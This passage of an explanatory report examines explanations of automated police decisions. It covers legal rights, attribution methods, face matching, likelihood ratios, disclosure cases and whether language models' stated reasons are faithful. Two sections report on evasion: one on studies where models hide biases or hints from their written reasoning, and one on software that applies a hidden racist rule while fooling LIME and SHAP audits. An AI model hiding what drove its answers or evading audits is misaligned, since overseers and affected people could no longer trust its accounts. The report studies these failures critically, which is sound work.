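The Article has three exceptions. It excludes systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure. It does not apply where EU or national law creates exceptions or restrictions, which could be important in policing because governments often restrict access to information about investigations. Finally, it applies only if EU law does not provide the same right elsewhere. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, therefore expects the Article to have limited practical impact,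 because the GDPR already provides a similar right. This limitation matters much less for police decisions, because the Directive contains no equally explicit right.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the 2026 amendments delayed three sections of Chapter III, which cover the classification of high-risk systems and most duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not affect it.

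The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act may have almost no effect for now, because Article 111(2) gives existing systems a grace period. It covers the whole Act except the bans in Article 5, not only the postponed duties, and every system police use today is old enough to qualify. On a literal reading, someone stopped this month would have no right under Article 86 and might have to wait until August 2030 for one.

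The preamble to the amending Regulation supports a reasonable argument against this reading. It describes the grace period as a way to spare suppliers from redesigning and recertifying existing products, and explaining a decision requires neither. If the legislators had wanted to suspend the right to an explanation, they could also have postponed Article 86 along with the other duties. The literal reading seems stronger, but the question will remain open until a court rules on it.

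People also cannot ask for an explanation if they do not know that software was involved. Article 26 of the AI Act will generally require deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when those systems make, or help make, decisions about them. For law enforcement, the article instead applies the Directive's rules on information, which let states delay, limit or omit some information to protect an investigation.

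### The UK's new rules on automated decisions

The UK relaxed its own version of Article 11 on 5 February 2026, when new provisions of the Data Protection Act 2018 came into force. Previously, police could make significant decisions by automated means alone only if the law required or authorised them. Now they generally can if they put safeguards in place. For decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, police still need legal authority or the person's explicit consent.

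The safeguards include giving people information about the decision and letting them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act does not expressly require this information to explain why the system reached its result. Police can withhold the safeguards where necessary for purposes such as avoiding prejudice to an investigation. If they do, someone must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, but the person affected may not learn that the decision was made.

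A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. If officers always decide what to do with a face match, as the government holds, the safeguards would not apply to facial recognition. Inspectors found that some investigators treated the match as proof, and in those cases the government's view is harder to maintain. Clicking "confirmed" may not count as meaningful involvement.

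### Federal and state requirements in the United States

No general federal law gives a person stopped by US police a right to an explanation of a software output. Federal agencies have internal duties under M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that gave them a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. That category presumptively includes identifying suspects, forecasting crime and biometric identification. The practices include testing, an impact assessment, human oversight and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. Agencies can waive them in some circumstances. The 2024 memorandum it replaced also required agencies, subject to exceptions, to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, but M-25-21 does not.

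Several states limit how much weight police can give a face match. In Washington and Colorado, a match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause. In Maryland, police can use a match to establish probable cause only if they also have independently obtained evidence. These laws require officers to find other evidence that they can explain, but do not require anyone to explain the match. Finding other evidence is often easier than explaining the match and may prevent more wrongful arrests.

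In Virginia, police may not use a facial recognition match to establish probable cause in a warrant application. They may only use software that has achieved at least 98% true positives in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with little variation between demographic groups. However, a true positive rate does not measure how often the software makes false matches, which put innocent people at risk.

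### Rules on what software may infer

Laws may also restrict or prohibit some kinds of inference even if somebody can explain them. The Law Enforcement Directive defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their behaviour, location and movements, so an estimate of where a person lives could count. Profiling is generally lawful, but Article 11(3) prohibits it when it leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or health, even if the profile is accurate.

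The AI Act regulates crime prediction at three levels. Article 5 prohibits software that predicts whether an individual will offend "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. If police used a man's age, debts and neighbourhood to predict that he would become a burglar, they would probably break this rule. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Individual risk tools that use more than profiling are normally high-risk. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, points out that place-based prediction is neither banned nor high-risk unless it indirectly profiles individuals, even though biased police records can make it single out minority neighbourhoods.

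The ban covers only scores based "solely" on profiling, so a regulator can't tell whether it applies without knowing which inputs affected a score. A supplier might add one verifiable fact, such as a past conviction, and give it almost no weight. The list of inputs would then suggest that the system was lawful, even though an account of how much each input mattered might show otherwise.

The Act counts software as emotion recognition if it infers from a man's frown that he is angry, but not if it only detects the frown. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Police can use it, but the Act classifies it as high-risk. Deployers normally have to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition, unless the law permits the system for detecting or investigating crime.

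Accuracy rules work poorly for inferences about a person's emotions or future offending. An officer can check a face match by establishing who the person is, and an address by visiting it. Nobody can directly observe whether a man in a crowd felt hostile, so a supplier may test its software against other people's guesses about his expression. Predictions of offending are also hard to test because police who act on one may prevent the crime, or may watch the person closely and discover offences they would have missed in someone else.

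Gikay considers emotion recognition scientifically doubtful and among the most intrusive biometric tools, but would regulate it strictly instead of banning it. He thinks other behavioural tools could be valuable, such as one that detects signs of a suicide attempt in prison. This is a good example because staff could quickly check whether the prisoner was in danger, and a false alarm would do little harm. A tool that sent armed officers towards someone because he seemed angry would have neither advantage.

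The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* calls for more specific law on when police can use these technologies and whether their use requires extra safeguards. In a survey the ICO commissioned, 40% of people were uncomfortable with predictions about their emotional state, and the same share with predictions from their behaviour. The ICO describes emotion analysis as "highly contested". If an inference has no reliable scientific basis, a clear explanation of how the software reached it would not justify acting on it.

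### Who can demand which explanation

The table groups the main duties by who can rely on them and what someone must explain.

| Owed to | The system in general | This output | The output's part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer or police force | AI Act Article 13, from December 2027. *Bridges* requires UK forces to investigate possible bias. | Article 13 requires enough information to interpret the output, from December 2027. | No separate duty |
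| Supervisor or regulator | AI Act Article 77 gives access to documentation. M-25-21 requires US agencies to assess high-impact systems. | No express duty to explain | No express duty to explain |
| Person affected | The passenger data ruling requires an understanding of how the criteria and programs work. | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, for automated decisions under the GDPR. Recital 38 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which is not binding by itself. | AI Act Article 86, with doubts about existing systems. UK law requires information about solely automated decisions, with exceptions. |
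| Court | The passenger data ruling covers the criteria and the operation of the programs. | The passenger data ruling covers the grounds and evidence for the decision, which may include the reason for a match. | *Terry* requires articulable facts for a stop. Some US states require evidence beyond a face match. |

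## How explanations are produced and where they fail

The method for explaining an automated decision depends on the type of system. Risk scores usually come from named inputs such as past arrests, so an analyst can work out how much each one mattered. Face matching software compares long lists of numbers that don't correspond to named features. A language model can write a reason for its answer, but that reason may have little to do with how it produced the answer.

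### Dividing a risk score among its inputs

The man in the earlier example scored 71 on a system that flags anyone above 60. Suppose the software uses three facts about him: an arrest in 2021, two police stops in the past year, and an address in an area with many reported crimes. Someone with none of these would score 20, so the explanation has to account for the other 51 points. An analyst can run the software on every combination of the three facts.

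| Facts included | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Arrest | 23 |
| Stops | 32 |
| Address | 42 |
| Arrest and stops | 49 |
| Arrest and address | 45 |
| Stops and address | 54 |
| All three | 71 |

In this hypothetical example, the arrest adds 3 points by itself but 17 if the man also has the two stops, because the software gives stops more weight for someone with an arrest record. The arrest's contribution therefore has no single obvious value.

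In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem, which was how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, give the formula for the share of input i:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the software has only those inputs. The last bracket is the amount that input i adds to the score when it joins S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random ordering of all the inputs. So an input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over all possible orders.

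With three inputs, the fraction is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both other inputs, and 1/6 if it contains one of them. For the arrest:

φ(arrest) = 1/3 × (23 − 20) + 1/6 × (49 − 32) + 1/6 × (45 − 42) + 1/3 × (71 − 54) = 10

The same calculation gives 19 points for the stops and 22 for the address, and the three values add up to exactly 51.

The analyst needed eight runs for three inputs but would need more than a million for 20. SHAP, a popular method that applies Shapley values to machine learning, therefore usually samples the combinations of inputs. A version called TreeSHAP can calculate exact values quickly for models built from decision trees. LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of a person's data, runs the software on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

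### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation in 2017 as a way to inform people without revealing the whole model. The man could learn that without the 2021 arrest he would have scored 54, and the system would not have flagged him.

He could not have worked this out from the Shapley values. If he subtracted the arrest's 10 points from 71, he would get 61 and conclude that the system would have flagged him anyway. But the 10 points are an average over all the combinations, including some unlike his own record. The counterfactual is better for finding out whether a mistaken arrest record mattered, and anyone with the archived software can check it in one run.

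However, the same case can have several true counterfactuals. Without the stops the man would have scored 45, and without the address 49, so any one of the three changes would have cleared him. A police force that expected criticism for scoring people by neighbourhood could mention only the arrest. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) is about this kind of selective explanation. If the score has only a few inputs, the force could list every change that would have brought it below the threshold on its own.

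A counterfactual also changes one entry in the record without changing other entries that may have resulted from it. If officers stopped the man twice because they knew about his arrest, without the arrest he might have had no stops either and scored 42. The software cannot calculate this because its data do not include the officers' reasons for stopping him.

### Why explanations of the same score differ

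The Shapley values depend on whom the analyst compares the man with. The values above come from comparing him with someone who has no arrest, no stops and a quieter address. Suppose the analyst instead compared him with someone who had been in custody before, and so also had an arrest. His arrest would then get 0 points, the stops 26 and the address 22, even though the software and his score would be the same.

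Sarpong and Commey show that the credit an explanation gives each input can depend on the comparison case, even when a model just multiplies two inputs. When both inputs are 1, each gets half the credit if both are 0 in the comparison case, but the second gets all of it if only the second is 0 there. Both answers are correct, so an explanation should state the comparison it uses.

Explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen this happen. One recalled a refused loan for which one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. In a separate study with 24 data scientists, in 86% of responses participants either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their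 favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

*XALIGN* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing explanations, found that two versions of SHAP and LIME still sometimes disagreed on whether an input raised or lowered the output. Agreement makes an explanation less likely to be a quirk of one method, but it does not prove that the model has learned a correct or causal relationship.

Retraining the software can change the explanation too. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that if inputs are closely correlated, no ranking of their overall importance to a model can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete (placing every input in order) all at once. Arrests and stops often go together, so one training run might rely mainly on arrests and the next on stops, with almost the same predictions. Such rankings were unstable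 in 68% of 77 public datasets. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that different types of model can also make the same predictions but differ in which inputs mattered.

Despite Caraker and colleagues' theorem, a police force can still explain one score from one archived version. But the theorem means the force should be careful about announcing that "arrests are the most important factor", since the next update could reverse the order for no good reason. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging results from at least 25 trained models, which gives stable rankings but reports interchangeable inputs as tied. Another option is to explain correlated inputs as a group, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) does. In the example, the man's arrest and stops can be grouped as past contact with police, which accounts for 29 points.

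### When an attribution is no better than a guess

An officer who sees that the man's two stops contributed 19 points to his score may be wrong to infer that a third stop would raise it. The 19 points come from comparing two stops with none, and a complicated model could give its highest score to people with exactly two.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem extends to any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and the average output for the comparison group. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties.

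In the theorem, a user sees only an input's attribution and must decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the person, such as "the score rises with more stops" and "the score falls". Specificity is the lowest probability, across all models that fit the first description, that the user correctly keeps it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, across all models that fit the second, that the user correctly switches to it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

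specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user could do equally well by ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin. For example, if a rule is right at least 80% of the time for every rising model, it must be wrong at least 80% of the time for some falling model.

The proof relies on the comparison group, because an attribution depends partly on how the model scores people very different from the man. A flexible model can score those people in almost any way, so two models can attribute the same 19 points to his stops even though a third stop would raise his score under one model and lower it under the other.

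The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that every attribution is wrong. It applies to flexible models, such as neural networks, with inputs that can take more than a few values. These methods do work for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. But the problem also appeared in tests on real data, for which Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each dataset. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether to raise or lower an input to increase the output, and at telling which inputs the output was sensitive to. Simpler methods that look only at small changes, including LIME, sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

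Their alternative is to ask a precise question and run the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, an analyst can see how a third stop would affect the man's score by changing the two to a three and running the model again. Police can do this only if they have kept the same version of the software and the man's original data.

### Hiding a racist rule from an explanation

A dishonest supplier could also manipulate the explanation. LIME and SHAP test software on altered copies of real records, and many of these copies look unlike any real person's record. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained a program to recognise the altered copies, then built software that applied a racist rule to real records and a harmless one to the copies.

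"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes a model that applies a hidden discriminatory rule to real records and a harmless rule to the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate to explain it. The method was tested on the records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The hidden rule rated every African American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk, but LIME reported an invented, irrelevant input as the most important factor in every test case. The method worked less often on SHAP, moving race out of first place in 84% of cases when the harmless rule used one irrelevant input and 67% when it used two.

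*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but an auditor who does not rely only on explanations could easily catch this fraud by running the software on real records and comparing the results by race. The auditor would have to use the same version as the police and choose the records independently of the supplier.

### Using models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand directly, because an explanation added afterwards may not describe what the model did. Such a model might be a short list of rules or a points table. The man could then see the rule that adds 14 extra points for stops combined with an arrest, and dispute the rule as well as the facts.

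Simple models seem to predict reoffending as accurately as complex ones, or nearly so, although Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks often do better in general. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested a simple formula on the Broward County data that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS, which can draw on up to 137 facts about a person. The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, so it is hard to justify an opaque model for this task when the difference is so small.

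Both models were wrong about a third of defendants, so a readable model may still be a poor basis for police action, though it is easier to see why. The address scores in ICE's ELITE tool also look suitable for a readable model, since the agency could in principle show agents the calculation, such as 60 points for a health record and 31 for the record's age.

Rudin's argument is much weaker for photographs. A single pixel, unlike an arrest, means nothing by itself, and nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises faces in CCTV as well as a neural network does. Police would therefore have to give up face matching, accept its opacity, or find a design that is partly interpretable.

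### Why a face match comes without reasons

A neural network produces the biometric template for each face, often a list of 512 numbers, and the software compares two templates, commonly by cosine similarity. For templates a and b, this is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. With only three numbers in each template, (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) would have a similarity of 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. Templates that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0.

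The individual numbers in a template may not mean anything on their own. If an engineer rotated every template in the same way, as one might turn a map, all the numbers would change but every similarity score would stay the same. So an explanation that "number 212 was high in both faces" would be true but would not give an officer a reason they could state in court.

Some tools use heat maps to show which parts of a face mattered to a match. *Found in Translation* (2025) describes one method, in which software covers one part of the face at a time, such as the eyes, and measures how much the similarity score changes. When the researchers pasted another person's eyes onto a photograph, the map highlighted the copied area. A map like this could help an investigator see that a match depended on a pair of glasses or a logo at the edge of the picture.

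A bright patch over the eyes in a saliency map shows that covering them changed the match score. It does not show what the software found similar about them, or that the similarity is unusual. The map for two strangers with a high score will also have bright patches, so a convincing map is not evidence that the match is correct. There is also some evidence that face recognition networks process faces as a whole, in which case the effect of the eyes depends on the rest of the face.

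Researchers can test a heat map by removing the supposedly important areas first and measuring how quickly the score falls. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) describes software that did well on such tests because it compares small patches of the two faces, some only 28 pixels square, so the map follows the real calculation more closely. The map is also much faster to make than another kind that requires 2,260 runs of the network. But when two photographs showed the same person from different angles, sometimes only 20% of the patches matched best with the patch in the same position. A neural network still judges each patch, so the map shows more about where the faces are similar than about what makes them similar.

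### What a likelihood ratio adds

Since nobody can say why two faces have a score of 0.71, it may be more useful to explain how strong that score is as evidence. A likelihood ratio does this:

LR = P(score if the images show the same person) / P(score if they show different people)

Analysts estimate the two probabilities from many pairs of images already known to show either the same person or different people. Suppose that scores of about 0.71 occur in 2% of same-person pairs and 0.002% of different-person pairs. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000. The score alone doesn't establish this ratio, because another product might give 0.71 to most pairs of different people.

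A ratio of 1,000 does not mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that police have the right man. Those odds also depend on the other evidence:

odds after the match = odds before the match × LR

If the suspect and 10,000 other people were equally likely to be the person on CCTV, the odds that it was the suspect are 1 to 10,000 before the match. The match raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to the suspect and ten others, the same match would raise the odds to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

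The ratio is reliable only if the test pairs resemble the case. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested eight face recognition systems on images of 4,991 computer-generated people from 18 ancestry groups. With passport photos, results hardly differed between groups. With simulated CCTV and video, a single method for converting scores into ratios gave values that were too high for some groups and too low for others. Relative to the average for all groups, the ratios were about twice as high as they should have been for Indonesian faces and about 40% of the right value for Northern European ones. A reported ratio of 1,000 would therefore be weaker evidence against an Indonesian suspect than against a Norwegian one.

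Photographs of real people showed the same general pattern. The gap between the most overstated and most understated groups ranged from less than twofold to almost fifteenfold, depending on the photographs and the software. More accurate systems were not fairer. Accounting for image quality made one system's ratios for video much better overall but did not reduce the gap. Another correction, which compares each image with a set of 600 other faces, reduced the average gap on simulated video from more than fivefold to about twofold.

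Look-alikes are a harder problem. Geradts made artificial "twins" by generating two people from the same description. Between 73% and 82% of these pairs had a ratio above 1, which wrongly supports the claim that they are the same person. For other look-alikes, 7% to 9% of pairs had a ratio above 100. Database searches are designed to find the most similar face among millions, so if the right person is not in the database, the top candidate will be a look-alike. A ratio based on random pairs of strangers will then exaggerate the evidence against that candidate.

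### When a language model gives its own reasons

Police forces are beginning to use language models to read and write case documents. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 possible uses in England and Wales, some of which are already being tested. They include summarising intelligence reports, finding where witness statements support each other, and listing what a statement fails to prove. If a model adds an invented detail to a witness statement, prosecutors might charge someone on weak evidence, or the defence might discover the error and use it to discredit an honest witness.

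Unlike face recognition software, a language model can explain its answers in plain English. Suppose a detective gives one a burglary file and asks for leads, and it names the victim's cousin, citing phone records that place him nearby. The file also contains the detective's note, "probably the cousin". The model may have followed the note and then used the phone records to justify its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this a shortcut, meaning that information passes from the request to the answer without going through the written reasoning, which can still look plausible.

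In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a man or a woman was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations mentioned skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, the model chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations still never mentioned gender, so nobody could have discovered the bias by reading any one of them.

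Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tested whether this reasoning more accurately reflects how the models reach their answers. They typically add a hint to a multiple-choice question, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges using it. In a 2025 study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test of 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with a newer DeepSeek model the highest. The average was 53.9% for hints that encouraged the model to agree with somebody's opinion, which most resemble the detective's note.

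These percentages are approximate because it is not always clear what counts as an admission. Three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The tests also used exam questions, so a model reading a police file might do better or worse. Even if 90% of explanations included an admission, a detective would not know which ones lacked it.

A detective who sees only a model's final answer may miss what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Police might see only the answer, since some suppliers withhold the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers summaries of it, and several Anthropic models leave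 it out by default. Even the full reasoning may reveal less in future, because models that are better at predicting text also tend to be better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

An experiment is more reliable than asking the model to explain itself. An investigator could run the same request 20 times with the detective's note and 20 times without it, and count how often the model names the cousin. If it did so 18 times with the note and 5 times without, the note mattered, whatever explanation the model gave. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a related test, in which a model proposes a change that would reverse its own answer and researchers check whether the change works. To run either test on a real case, police would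 need the exact request, the documents and the model version.

A detective reading a model's summary of a case file may not need to know why the model included a sentence, only whether the file supports it. In that case, a link to the relevant page of a witness statement is more useful than an explanation. But if the summary leaves out an alibi, no link will show that it is missing, so somebody still has to read the original documents before an arrest.

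### When a better tool would not help

Some of these failures are technical. Programmers can calculate Shapley values more exactly, suppliers can state which comparison group they used, and laboratories can calibrate likelihood ratios on more varied faces. Suppliers could also choose to let police see a model's full reasoning. Other failures would remain even with a perfect explanation of the software, because their causes lie outside it.

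Suppose a man gives his brother's name when police arrest him, and an officer saves his photograph under that name. Years later, software correctly matches the photograph to a burglar on CCTV, and police arrest the brother. A heat map would show a real resemblance, the likelihood ratio would be high, and a careful reviewer would agree that the two images show the same man. To find the mistake, someone would need to know how the officer had checked the name. If a clinic typed "Flat 12" instead of "Flat 21", an address tool's explanation could also accurately list a recent health record as the source of its top result, even though the address was wrong.

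Risk scores have a deeper version of this problem, because software that learns from arrests predicts arrests rather than crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood twice as much as another, they may arrest more of its residents for the same behaviour, and the software will add points for living there. The man's 22 points for his address would then faithfully explain his score, but they would not show whether people in his area commit more crime or just meet more police officers. An analyst would need other evidence to find out, such as surveys of crime victims.

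There is also a limit to how faithful a short explanation can be. The only complete account of a large neural network's output is the calculation itself, which has millions of steps or more and which nobody could follow. Courts have asked for explanations that people can understand, but anything short enough for a detective or a suspect to read has to leave something out. A better tool could choose more sensibly what to leave out, but someone would first have to specify what the reader wants to know. The man flagged at 71 might want to know whether the arrest was really his, whether he would have been flagged without it, or whether police should be scoring people by address at all.

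## Secrecy, disclosure and challenge in court

Testing an explanation requires the records behind it, which police, prosecutors or suppliers may refuse to hand over. They usually cite trade secrets, the protection of police methods, the privacy of other people in the data, or the risk that suspects will adapt. Each is a good reason to withhold only some parts of a decision log.

### Four grounds for secrecy

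A company that sells face-matching software may own little of value except its code and trained model. A rival that obtained them through a court case could copy years of work, and good suppliers might stop selling to police. New Jersey's association of police chiefs, NJSACOP (2025), objected in a murder case to disclosing source code for a tool that had played "only a minimal role" and whose results prosecutors would not use at trial. The trade-secret argument covers the code, the model's weights and perhaps the training data. It hardly covers the similarity score, candidate list, threshold or operator's name, because a rival could not build a product from them.

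Some police methods stop working once suspects know about them. If a shoplifting trial revealed where detectives had hidden a number-plate camera, a gang under investigation for murder could drive around it. Police can reasonably withhold the camera's location, current watchlists and details of unfinished investigations. They have less justification for hiding from a defendant that they used facial recognition, since the public already knows that police use it.

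The privacy of other people matters most for candidate lists, which contain photographs of people who merely resemble the suspect. Giving their names to someone accused of murder could put them in danger. A police force can remove the names and faces but still disclose the number of candidates and their ranks and scores. This is not enough if the defence argues that another candidate committed the crime, because the defence then needs to know who that person is. A judge could let the lawyers see the names but forbid them to tell anyone else.

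The fear of adaptation is strongest for criteria that people can easily change. If smugglers learned that border police flag passengers who pay cash and travel without luggage, they would pay by card and pack a suitcase. But nobody can change a past arrest, and publishing a system's error rate does little to help a suspect evade it. Some adaptation also causes harm that the public should know about. If immigrants learn that ICE's ELITE tool uses health records to find addresses, some may avoid clinics. Keeping the source secret might prevent that, but then legislators could not decide whether finding people this way justifies the damage to public health.

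### A secret score in Wisconsin

The best-known US ruling on a secret algorithm concerns the prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. But the judge cited them when ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

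Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, partly because he could not check the accuracy of the secret formula behind his COMPAS scores. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer would not disclose the "trade secret" algorithm and said he had not designed the tool for sentencing. Loomis could see his scores and the answers that produced them, but not how much each answer counted. His expert testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

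In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016), the state's Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had considered the defendant's risk scores. The trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without them. The court allowed judges to consider such scores if other factors supported the sentence, and required presentence reports to warn that the developer keeps the weighting secret. Because of that secrecy, Loomis could dispute an error in his arrest record but not the number of points that an arrest added. The warning is of limited use because a judge who reads it still cannot tell how much weight a high score deserves.

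### Thirteen questions about a face search

In November 2019 a gunman robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. State analysts found no match for the surveillance images and offered to search again if they had a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective took stills from it, ran a search and returned Francisco Arteaga's custody photograph as a "possible match". Two shop employees, one of whom had not been there during the robbery, then picked him from a set of photographs.

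Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items about the search, from the name of the software to its source code. A trial judge refused, but in *State v. Arteaga* (2023) an appeals court ordered prosecutors to provide all of them. Prosecutors then said they could not, largely because the search had taken place in another state, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty to go home to his children. Public defenders told the Monitor that prosecutors in other cases had also said they had no such information and had told defence lawyers to subpoena it themselves.

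The state's Supreme Court reconsidered the list in a murder case in June 2026. An informant had watched footage recorded about two blocks from a fatal shooting, identified one man as "Fat Daddy" and given police his Instagram username. An officer ran the profile photograph through a face search, which returned Tybear Miles among other candidates. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to hand over the same 13 items as in Arteaga's case.

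In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), Justice Fasciale wrote for a unanimous court that the list was not a checklist for every case, but that basic information about the tool and its use would usually be "the minimum necessary to safeguard a defendant's right to a fair trial". The table groups the 13 items and gives the result for each.

| Items requested | How the defence could use them | Result in *Miles* |
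|---|---|---|
| Software name, maker and version | Find independent tests of that version | Disclose |
| Original search photograph and edited copies | See whether someone altered the image to get a match | Disclose |
| Matched photograph and candidate list, with ranks and scores | Find other possible suspects | Police had already disclosed part |
| Meaning of the scores, and results in federal tests | Judge how strong the match was | Disclose |
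| Error rates | Estimate the risk of a false match | Disclose key metrics, including public documents |
| Size and upkeep of the database | Judge how likely a look-alike was | Disclose information about the database |
| Operator's report and qualifications | Question the human review | Disclose |
| Facial measurements and their weights | Examine how the software compares faces | Not expressly decided; withheld for now if proprietary |
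| Source code | Look for programming errors | Withheld for now |

For proprietary items, the court used a test from *State v. Pickett* (2021), a case about DNA software. The prosecution must first show good cause for secrecy. The defendant must then show a particular need. The judge considers the basis for the request, how specific it is, whether a protective order could safeguard the supplier's property, and any other relevant facts. Arteaga had submitted an expert's statement explaining why he needed the details. Miles had no comparable evidence, and his lawyer told the court he did not know how helpful the code would be, so the court left the question open.

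This approach could require defendants to prove they need information they have never seen. But it makes sense to start with the basic records, which are easier to produce and often more useful. Miles received four pages from what appeared to be two searches. In one he ranked eighth out of ten, and in the other, five photographs of him took the top five places. The state police said they had no record of any request in the case, and the public defender's office said it was "very unclear" where the results had come from. A decision log with the time, system and operator of each search could have shown their source, which the source code could not have done.

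### Reports that nobody could check

The Canadian company Global Intelligence sells Cybercheck, a tool it says can work out from public data where someone was, sometimes years earlier. Cybercheck builds a "cyber profile" from a person's email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers, then reports which wireless devices the profile connected to. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified in 2022 that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches. WIRED's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) found 13 cases in which prosecutors had planned to use Cybercheck reports at trial. In two Ohio murder trials, the defence did not challenge the reports, and both defendants were found guilty.

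In another Ohio case, Cybercheck placed Phillip Mendoza at the scene of a murder on 20 August 2020, with a stated accuracy of 93.13%, but the murder took place on 2 August. His lawyer noticed that a police employee had apparently entered the wrong date. A second report gave the correct date and was otherwise identical, including the time of day. The company stood by both reports and said such repetition was "not uncommon". Prosecutors dropped the evidence two days before a hearing on its reliability. Mendoza later pleaded guilty, so the faults in the reports do not mean that police had the wrong man.

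Defence lawyers in other Ohio cases asked for the software, the algorithms and the data behind the reports. Prosecutors gave them the reports and the other information they had, but said they could not obtain the algorithms. Mosher testified that he would not "blindly send" such material to defence experts, even under a protective order, though in another case he had offered to spend days showing experts how it worked. Trial judges responded by excluding the reports.

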